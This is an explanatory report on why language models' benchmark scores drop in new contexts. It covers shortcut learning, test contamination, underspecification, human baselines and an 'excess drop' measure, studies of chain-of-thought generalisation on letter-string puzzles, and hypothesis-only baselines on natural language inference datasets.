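# Language Models in New Contexts: Why Benchmark Accuracy Fails to Transfer, and Tests That People Still Pass

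## What a benchmark score says, and what counts as a new context

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually accuracy, the percentage of items a model gets right. Since the late 2010s, researchers have repeatedly seen models score high on a well-known benchmark, then score lower when the questions are altered in ways that hardly trouble people. Later models caught up on many of the altered tests, sometimes within months. Knowing what the original score measured helps explain both the drop and the later improvement.

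### Training, testing and guessing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, when its predictions are wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, and may do so by training it further on examples from one field (fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct.

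Researchers commonly test a language model in one of two ways. The older way is to fine-tune the model on solved examples of a task and then test it on other examples of the same task. The newer way, prompting, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The tester writes the question into the model's input, perhaps after a few solved examples, and reads the answer.

Either way, the tester wants items that the model has not seen. For decades, researchers got them by randomly splitting one collection of data into a training part and a test part (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). The items in such a standard test set come from the same source as the training items, and people wrote them in the same way. Testing on them can reveal that a model has only memorised its training answers, but not that it relies on a quirk of the collection, because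 both parts share the quirk. Models improved very quickly on this kind of test. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year.

Keeping training and test data separate is harder to guarantee with prompted models, because their training data come from across the internet and most developers disclose little about what the data contain. Some testers therefore keep their test items secret. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government programme planned to start in summer 2026, holds its test data in a sealed environment. Its organisers still warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

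*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A score of 92% is direct evidence only that the model answered 92% of these problems correctly. We can infer from the score that the model can reason mathematically, but that inference may be good or bad.

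Even read narrowly, a benchmark score can mean two things. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Transfer requires more than generalized accuracy, because the model must keep its accuracy on questions that differ in some respect but still call for the same skill.

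A score also has to be compared with chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. Chance level is 25% with four answer options, 50% with two, and close to zero when the answer is a free-form number. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) used a set of detective puzzles as a comparison test. The model Olmo 3 scored 28% on them, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that close to chance has almost no room to fall, so an unchanged score on such a test is weak evidence of anything.

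### Ways a context can change

From here on, a new context means a change in wording, numbers, rules, source or task that leaves the required skill the same. An invented example is the item "Mia has 12 apples and gives 5 to Tom. How many does she have left?" The lines below, also invented, change it in six ways.

| What changes | Invented item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | Tom gets 5 of Mia's 12 apples. How many does Mia keep? | 7 |
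| Numbers | Mia has 83 apples and gives 47 to Tom. How many does she have left? | 36 |
| Irrelevant addition | Mia has 12 apples, 3 of them rather small, and gives 5 to Tom. How many does she have left? | 7 |
| Rules | All numbers here are in base 9. Mia has 12 apples and gives 5 to Tom. How many does she have left? | 6 |
| Source of the text | From a product review: "Box of 12 glasses, 5 arrived smashed." How many arrived whole? | 7 |
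| Whole task | When a bell rings, every tile next to a red tile turns red. A row reads red, blue, blue. What does it read after one ring? | red, red, blue |

(In base 9 the count rolls over at nine, so "12" means eleven.)

The claim that two problems test the "same skill" is much safer for some rows of this table than for others, and it is easiest to make when only the wording changes. New numbers can make a problem harder, since 83 minus 47 needs borrowing and 12 minus 5 hardly does. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME mathematics competition, which bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so success there would not predict success with larger ones. A changed rule slows people down as well. In the last row, the shared skill is something like "apply a stated rule to a small case", and a critic could fairly object that this is no longer the skill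 of the apple problem.

Hupkes and colleagues, who classified more than 400 papers, use a different list. They put changes of source under domains, and list tasks and robustness separately. They also include new combinations of familiar parts, new grammatical structures and other languages. Languages fit awkwardly here because people are not good at carrying a skill from one language to another, so human performance is a poor standard for comparison.

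Whether a context is new also depends on the model's training data. A chatty product review is a new source for a model whose only examples of the task came from an encyclopedia, but probably not for a model pre-trained on much of the public internet.

### Shortcuts and contamination

Suppose a score does fall in a new context. Two explanations come up again and again.

One reason accuracy can drop in a new context is that the model had been using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in one dataset but is not what the task's makers want to test. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on the standard test set,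 which had the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

At least three rules would have passed the standard test, which were to classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More pictures from the same source could not have distinguished these rules. This also happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its prediction.

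The other explanation is contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. Spiesberger and colleagues distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item word for word, from semantic duplicates, which pose an equivalent problem in other words. Developers' usual filters look for matching strings of text, so they miss most semantic duplicates. Such duplicates are common in at least one openly published training corpus.

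A model can both depend on shortcuts and memorise test items, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. A model that depends on a shortcut should do well on new items that contain the cue and badly on items that don't. A model that has memorised test items should do worse on new ones, even if their writers followed the original procedure exactly.

### Why people have to take the new test too

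A model may also score lower on a new test because the items are harder, ambiguous or wrongly marked. The main protection against misreading such a drop is a human baseline, which is the measured score of a described group of people on the same items under stated conditions. The group must be described because crowdworkers and specialists can score very differently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and the conditions of the test. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

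A drop in the model's score on the new test reflects the test's difficulty or faults if people's scores drop as much. But if people score as well as before, the skill is evidently still enough to answer the items, and the drop reflects something about the model.

Similar human scores on an old and a new test rule out crude faults, but subtle ones can remain, as a long argument over image recognition showed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. People did about equally well on both, according to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which suggested that the models were at fault. A later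 reanalysis, summarised in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), found a statistical bias in how photographs were selected for the new set. Correcting for it reduced the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the gap to photographs with several valid labels, of which the scoring rule accepts only one.

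### The excess drop

The comparison with people fits into one number. The excess drop is the fall in a model's score from the old test to the new one, minus the fall in the human score:

$$\text{excess drop} = (M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})$$

In an invented example, a model scores 92% on the old test and 61% on the new one, a fall of 31 points. People score 94% and 91%, a fall of 3 points. The model's excess drop is 31 − 3 = 28 points.

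*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested more than 100 models on new versions of SQuAD, a benchmark whose questions ask for a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions under nearly the original protocol, with only the source of the passages changed. The models' average F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The human baseline, which the researchers supplied themselves after practice, fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the models' excess drops were 3.7, 11.1 and 14.4 points. These models date from 2020 or earlier and were trained specifically for SQuAD. General-purpose models, which receive such questions in a prompt, have since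 replaced them at the frontier.

The number leaves out a lot, including sampling error. If each of the four scores in the invented example rests on 200 independent answers, the 95% margin on the excess drop is about ±9 points. With 50 answers each it is about ±19, and with 10,000 about ±1.3. The margins for human scores are usually wider than this calculation gives, because a few people supply many answers each and one person's mistakes tend to be correlated. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

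Ceiling effects are harder to see. People near 100% have more skill than the test requires, so a moderate rise in difficulty barely changes their score, while the same rise can lower a weaker test-taker's score by many points. If people go from 99% to 97% and a model goes from 80% to 60%, the model's drop is 18 points larger. But the odds of a correct answer (right answers per wrong one) fall more for the people, by a factor of about 3.1 against 2.7 for the model. In the first example, the model did worse on both measures, with its odds falling by a factor of about 7.4 against 1.5 for people.

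The size of a drop in accuracy should also be judged against the score expected from guessing. A model that falls from 92% to 61% keeps only about a quarter of its margin over guessing if the questions have two answer options, and about half if they have four.

Starting scores cause trouble when the comparison is between models. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second loses far more and still finishes ahead. Their remedy is to fit a trend through many ordinary models, which gives an expected new score $\beta(x)$ for any old score $x$, and to measure how far a particular model $f$ lands above or below it:

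$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the old and new accuracies, and $\rho$ is called effective robustness. Effective robustness compares a model with other models, while the excess drop compares it with people, so a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

An excess drop also doesn't show what caused it. A shortcut, contamination or an unnoticed flaw in the new test can each produce an excess drop of 28 points, and telling them apart takes a test designed for the purpose. Some researchers train small models from scratch on artificial data, so that they know every item the model has seen. Others write challenge sets, which are small tests on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, or collect questions that a chosen model gets wrong. New items written to an old benchmark's instructions help expose contamination,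 and familiar questions with altered numbers, wording or rules show how much a model depends on the familiar form. Researchers also use puzzles that need no special knowledge, and easy questions that they ask a model many times to see whether it ever gets them wrong.

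## Why high accuracy need not carry over: theory and models trained from scratch

Four overlapping arguments explain how a model can score well on a standard test set and badly elsewhere. They attribute the failure to different causes: the rule the model learned, the training procedure that produced that rule, the people who wrote the data, or the model's tendency to predict text. Experiments on models trained from scratch (from random starting weights) show some of these causes in isolation.

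### Shortcuts and the make-up of a test

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a model could learn into nested groups. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Some rules fit the training data but fail on a standard test set because they fit accidents of individual examples, which is known as overfitting. The rules that succeed on both sets include the intended rule and the shortcuts.

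Data can contain shortcuts even when it is collected carefully. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow" in an ordinary collection of photographs, and image classifiers that relied on it failed on a cow at the beach. Training adds to the problem because it rewards any feature that separates the categories in the data, without requiring the model to combine it with features of the cow itself. Animals can also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

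An invented example shows how a shortcut affects a score. A model must decide whether a film review is positive or negative. Every review contains either "amazing" or "boring", and that word gives the right answer for 90% of the standard test set. The other 10% are exceptions, such as "an amazing waste of two hours". One model uses only that word. Another classifies 60% of the exceptions correctly and relies on the word for everything else. A third uses the full text of every review and misclassifies a random 10% of them.

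| Test set | Word-only model | Partly skilled model | Careful but fallible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (90% ordinary, 10% exceptions) | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Balanced (half and half) | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Exceptions only | 0% | 60% | 90% |

If $q$ is the share of ordinary reviews in a test and $s$ is the share of exceptions that a model can handle, the first two columns follow from

$$\text{accuracy} = q + (1-q)\,s$$

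with $s = 0$ for the word-only model and $s = 0.6$ for the partly skilled one. Nothing about either model changes from row to row. One researcher could truthfully report that the word-only model fell by 40 points, and another that it fell by 90, and the whole difference would come from how they put their tests together.

So the size of a collapse depends partly on the new test. Because a challenge set is designed to consist largely of exceptions, it reveals shortcuts well but gives a poor estimate of how often the model will fail in use. If one real review in ten is an exception, even the word-only model will be right nine times in ten. Still, blind guessing would score 50% here, so a model that scores 0% must be consistently following a wrong rule.

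### Equal scores, different models

The word-only model and the careful model both score 90% on the standard set, so a developer could not choose between them from that score alone. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit. The model that training returns can then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that fixes random choices like the model's starting weights.

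They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best possible standard score requires the shortcut. Their example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not contain. The most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink, so every well-trained model should share the fault. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule would score as well as the shortcut, but nothing in training favors the intended rule.

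Researchers can distinguish a structural failure from underspecification by training the same model several times, changing only the seed, and comparing the copies on a stress test, which is designed to probe behaviour that the standard test set doesn't examine. A structural failure should lower every copy's stress-test score, whereas underspecification should leave the copies with equal standard scores but widely varying stress-test scores. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

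Those models dated from 2020 or earlier, and each was built for one task. Retraining one of today's largest general-purpose models many times just to compare seeds would be extremely expensive. Still, a drop that a researcher measures on one trained model may be specific to that training run, and another run of the same recipe might have done better. Encouragingly, the argument also suggests that a model may be able to drop its shortcut without losing any standard accuracy.

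### When single words give answers away

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a statistical explanation of where cues like "amazing" come from, starting from a strict standard. They argue that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the right label, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in praise, sarcasm or a negated sentence. So with two labels, the probability of the label $y$, given that the word $x_i$ is present, should be exactly one half. They count any word for which this probability differs detectably from one half as an artifact of the dataset.

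Real datasets break the standard because people produce them. To model this, suppose a writer draws reviews from an unbiased source, where half of all reviews containing "amazing" are negative. Whenever a negative one comes up, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. Out of every 100 drawn reviews with the word, the 50 positive ones survive, along with $50(1-r)$ of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among the survivors is

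$$p = \frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If a writer discards one in five such reviews, the reviews containing the word are positive 56% of the time. Discarding eight in nine raises this to 90%, the strength of the cue in the film-review example. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model roughly reproduces the results of many known biases, not that people think this way.

The number of reviews does not appear in the formula, so more data from the same writers leaves the bias where it was. What grows is the evidence for it. The usual test statistic for a proportion is

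$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of examples containing the word. With a true share of 56%, an average sample of 100 examples gives a $z$ of about 1.1, which could easily be luck. With 10,000 examples, $z$ is about 11. Larger datasets therefore tend to show more artifacts, and a model can learn from them for the same reason that a statistician can detect them.

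The researchers ran this test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the reader decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They checked 28,000 words against a strict threshold and found a very large number of artifacts, including common words such as "for", "to" and "near". They then gave single words as input to ALBERT, a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. Words with a strong statistical link to a label raised the model's probability for that label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than weakly linked words did, depending on the label. The effect was 2.2 points for RoBERTa, another language model, which was fine-tuned on a different dataset called RTE. One-word inputs are unusual, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect in whole sentences. Both models had also learned the task from datasets of this kind. A present-day model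 that answers from a prompt may never have trained on the dataset's labels, which would give it less opportunity to learn the habits of the dataset's writers.

One can object that the definition is too broad. "Amazing" does usually signal praise, and a program for sorting real reviews ought to use it. Gardner and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to tests of understanding. They also found exceptions in their own data. In a grammar dataset, the pairing of "have" with "of" predicted the label almost perfectly because modern English hardly ever attaches "of" to that verb. An artifact in this sense is a warning that a model could score well without the understanding being tested, but it doesn't show whether a particular model did.

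### The pull towards probable text

These cues all belong to particular datasets. Language models can also use the usual patterns of text, a cue available almost everywhere. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) derives expectations about a language model from the problem its training poses, which consists of the next-word prediction task, the training text, and the model's architecture.

One of the paper's test cases is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding it takes no knowledge beyond the alphabet. The language models of 2023 could do it, though imperfectly, and the paper treats it as remarkable that next-word predictors could do it at all. Seen this way, errors should be more common when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. Bayes' rule makes the reason plain:

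$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose the hidden sentence is "The cat sat on the mug". The model's imperfect reading of the letters favours "mug" over "mat" by 5 to 1, but "mat" is 20 times as likely to end that sentence in ordinary English. Multiplying these odds gives 4 to 1 for "mat", so the model gets it wrong. If the hidden word were "mat" and the model read the letters equally well, the odds in its favour would be 100 to 1. The cipher and the model's skill at reading it are the same in both cases, yet the model would look like a good decoder on a test of familiar sentences and a bad one on a test of odd sentences.

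Cleaning up one benchmark would not remove this cue, since the model learned it in pre-training. The effect should shrink as the model gets better at reading the letters. If the letters favoured "mug" by 1,000 to 1, they would outweigh the 20-to-1 odds against it in ordinary English.

### Training on letter strings alone

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, carries over to problems unlike those in training. They made all the training data themselves so they would know exactly which cues their models had seen.

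Their data contain no sentences, only strings of letters and two operations. F1 is rot-13. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each training example gives a string and two operations, then the intermediate string, then the answer, so that APPL under F1 and then F2 becomes first NCCY and then CCYN. The researchers trained models of between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. On combinations of operations that had appeared in training, the models got the whole chain right 100% of the time. On new combinations the results looked like this:

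| Trained on | Tested on | Steps right | Answer right | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2, F2–F1, F2–F2 | F1–F1 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| F1–F2 | F2–F1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| F2–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures in the top half to the models copying the nearest pattern from training. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, was given the string HUSP and told to apply F1 twice. It wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, then switched to F2 and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. In the first row, the first instruction could serve as a cue for such copying, because every training example that began with F2 continued with F1. A model could therefore ignore the second instruction in those cases and still answer correctly. Every test example broke this pattern, as in the 0% row of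 the film-review example, so a model using that shortcut should score near zero.

In the bottom half, the models got every answer right, although they scored 0% on whole chains. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model could follow the familiar order and still arrive at the correct string. When the researchers added an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, the answers in the swapped-order tests also fell to 0%.

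Some of the other zeros mean very little. In the harshest conditions, models trained on only one operation scored 0% when tested on the other. But the symbol for the second operation never appeared in training, so the models had no way to infer its meaning, and a person in the same position would also have scored zero.

The tests of length are more informative. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five and six. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered with four letters. Its training data fitted "answer with four letters" and "answer with as many letters as you were given" equally well, which is a simple example of underspecification. When the researchers varied the effective length of the training text, performance on other lengths improved.

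To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. The lack of a human baseline matters here because some of the changes damage the problem itself, and nobody can work out what a letter was once a noise symbol has replaced it.

The models quickly learned the missing combination when fine-tuned on data that included only about 15 examples of it in every 100,000. Zhao and colleagues regard such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of inputs familiar to the models. The experiment doesn't distinguish this reading from another, that the models already had both operations and lacked only evidence that they combine freely.

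### Do small models stand in for large ones?

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke disputed the paper's conclusions. He put the model's size at about 600,000 parameters and doubted that its results would hold for models with a billion or more. He also argued that the task, a letter puzzle with one fixed procedure, requires only computation. Reasoning models try an approach and change course when one fails, usually in ordinary language, and the puzzle gives them no occasion to do so. Finally, he objected that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner and never with people, who also rely on templates and do worse outside their own field.

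Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection about size by also fine-tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both were perfect on familiar combinations, so models' unreliability at rot-13 in 2023 was not permanent. On new combinations of known operations, they scored 8.52% and 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither scored above 0.3% on problems with one or three steps. With 5% noise in the question, their scores fell from 100% to 32.3% and 10.0%.

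Larger models can evidently fail in the same way, at least after this training. But the training was severe. It used 24,000 updates on batches of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples in one narrow format, and may have overridden more flexible habits the models had before. We can infer little from this about a general-purpose model whose user explains the two operations in a prompt. The other objections still apply, since the task remains mechanical and no people took the test. In The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a reporter informally tried a leap-year question on which another model had contradicted itself, and found that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it easily. One question is weak evidence, but it shows how quickly an example of failure can go out of date.

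A better reply came in November from Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They used a similar puzzle, with strings of six symbols and five operations such as reversing, rotating and removing duplicates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on short chains of operations and tested it on longer ones.

| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
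|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step problems, steps written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three-step problems, steps written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three- and five-step problems, steps written out | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three-step problems, answer only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues' model, trained on chains of at most three steps, solved 79% of nine-step problems when it wrote out its steps. Zhao and colleagues' model was more than three times as large, yet it scored close to zero one step beyond its training. Size therefore cannot explain the difference, but the training data might. Although Liang and colleagues used only about 1,660 three-step examples, their data included more operations and longer chains than Zhao and colleagues' data.

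In a further test, the researchers excluded one operation from all multi-step training examples and showed it only in one-step problems. The models still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. Each written step repeated the current string and listed the operations still to do, which turned a long problem into a series of short ones. Without that record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

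Even this success was incomplete. If every step were equally reliable and errors were independent, 99.3% accuracy over three steps would mean 98% over nine (0.993³). The observed accuracy was 79%, so individual steps became less reliable in longer chains. Qwen3-4B's pre-training text, which the experimenters did not control, may also have included similar operations.

### Which novelty is hard

The contradictory results make more sense once "new" is defined. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences of operations and looked at what separated success from failure. They noticed that two different sequences can compute the same function. For example, when the most common letter in a string is a vowel, picking out the vowels and then finding the most common letter gives the same result as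 doing those steps in the opposite order.

This matters most for models that learn only final answers. Such models scored 0% when every new sequence amounted to a new function, even on sequences of two operations, but roughly 70% to 80% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data. Models that had learned to write out their steps did nearly perfectly on new sequences of the same length. The answer-only models had apparently learned whole functions, and seemed to combine operations only when the test contained a function they already knew. This problem resembles contamination by semantic duplicates and is as hard to filter out. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if their outputs agreed on 95% of inputs, models still scored 84% on a test supposedly free of equivalents.

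Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger model on real code. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs that did the same job, but only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this.

They also found that both kinds of model did worse when the test placed operations in positions, or next to neighbours, that were rare in training. Zhao and colleagues used only two operations, so leaving out one combination removed a pair of neighbours from training altogether, which made their test about as hard as such a test can be.

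In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed every arithmetic formula with up to six operators and trained models to recover a formula from 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs. Because they had the full list, they could measure each test formula's novelty as its distance from the training set, both in its structure and in the shape of its graph. Training on formulas that varied in both respects raised the success rate on a single attempt from about 10% to about 19%. When the answer had to have a structure outside the range of the training data, performance dropped by more than 30%. More computing power helped, but each doubling brought only about the same gain as the one before.

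Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for correct answers, somewhat reduces the dependence on training examples. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures absent from training, though some lopsided structures stayed difficult. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model that had practised on problems of at most four steps learned to solve longer ones.

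Models transfer less well to problems that require new operations. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs that simulate bouncing objects. They passed 60% to 70% of tests on unseen combinations of familiar features, but almost none that involved a qualitatively new kind of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports only weak transfer from building a search tree for single numbers to building one for points in space, which requires an extra splitting operation.

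Researchers still disagree about whether practice alone can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning did not improve a model's performance on chained problems unless the model had first seen some chained examples, even though it could already do every part. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier result.

### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts that a drop can happen. It does not predict how large the drop will be, or which model will suffer it. The inequality that Zhao and colleagues offer in support of their account shows why:

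$$R_{\text{new}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{new}}$ is the model's average loss, or penalty for errors, in the new context, and $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is its average loss on $n$ training examples. $B$ is the largest possible loss on one item. $\Delta$ measures how far the new problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). The last term allows for sampling error, and the statement holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

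This ceiling on the loss is often useless. If the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the ceiling is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, so any score from 0% to 100% would satisfy it. Liang and colleagues' nine-step problems also had no overlap with their three-step training examples, and the model scored 79% on them.

Liang and colleagues derive a ceiling that takes account of how a problem breaks down into steps:

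$$R_{\text{new}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes per step, and $R_i$ is its average loss on step $i$. The inequality explains how a model can succeed on a long, unseen problem if it has mastered the kinds of steps the problem needs. But the upper bound falls below the maximum loss only when the step losses add up to less than $\log 2/k$. With nine steps of 20 tokens each, the average loss per step would have to be under 0.004. A model with a higher average loss may still do well, but we can't tell from the inequality whether it will.

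## Experiments that expose a shortcut in a dataset

The theory does not establish which datasets contain a usable shortcut or which models follow it, so researchers have had to test for both. Some remove part of the question that should be necessary to answer it, then check whether a model still answers correctly. Others add or edit text so that the suspected cue points to a wrong answer.

### Covering the premise

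Much of this work uses natural language inference, the task behind the SNLI dataset. The first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. The instructions for SNLI's crowdworkers gave an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

| Hypothesis | Label |
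|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

A classifier should need the premise to label these hypotheses, since a different premise could make any of them true or false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by training a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each hypothesis, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from more varied sources, it scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%.

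The cues came from how the crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis per label, and many used the same strategies. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a contradiction, they added a negation or described someone as sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a neutral sentence, they invented a purpose or a cause. The word "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the original photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since the example above contains "animals", "outdoors" and a made-up purpose.

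To find out how much these cues helped models that do see the premise, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set in two. Items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right were "easy", and the rest were "hard". The best of three models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. That seems right, but the best model must also have used the premise a good deal, because it scored more than twice what guessing would earn on the hard items, where a model using only the classifier's cues would have scored 0%. The hard items may also be harder for everyone, and there is no separate human score on them.

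Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. Generating a dataset automatically doesn't always prevent the problem. On one dataset that a program had generated from templates, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result from a model that was given the premise (80.6%).

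Poliak and colleagues point out that a model can succeed without the premise even when the data isn't at fault. One of their datasets contains the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and someone who knows biology might reasonably lean towards a label before reading the premise.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove the cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data generated by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' cues are more like each other than like the crowdworkers' cues.

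### Balancing the cues

A hypothesis-only score shows that a cue is available. To see how much of a model's score depends on it, researchers can make the cue useless and test again. Niven and Kao (2019) did this in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, using a task about everyday arguments. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the solver picks which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

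They fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 20 times with different random seeds. The best run scored 77.0%, only about three points below people without training in the task (79.8%). People with training scored 90.9%. The median run scored 71.2%, and five runs barely learned anything.

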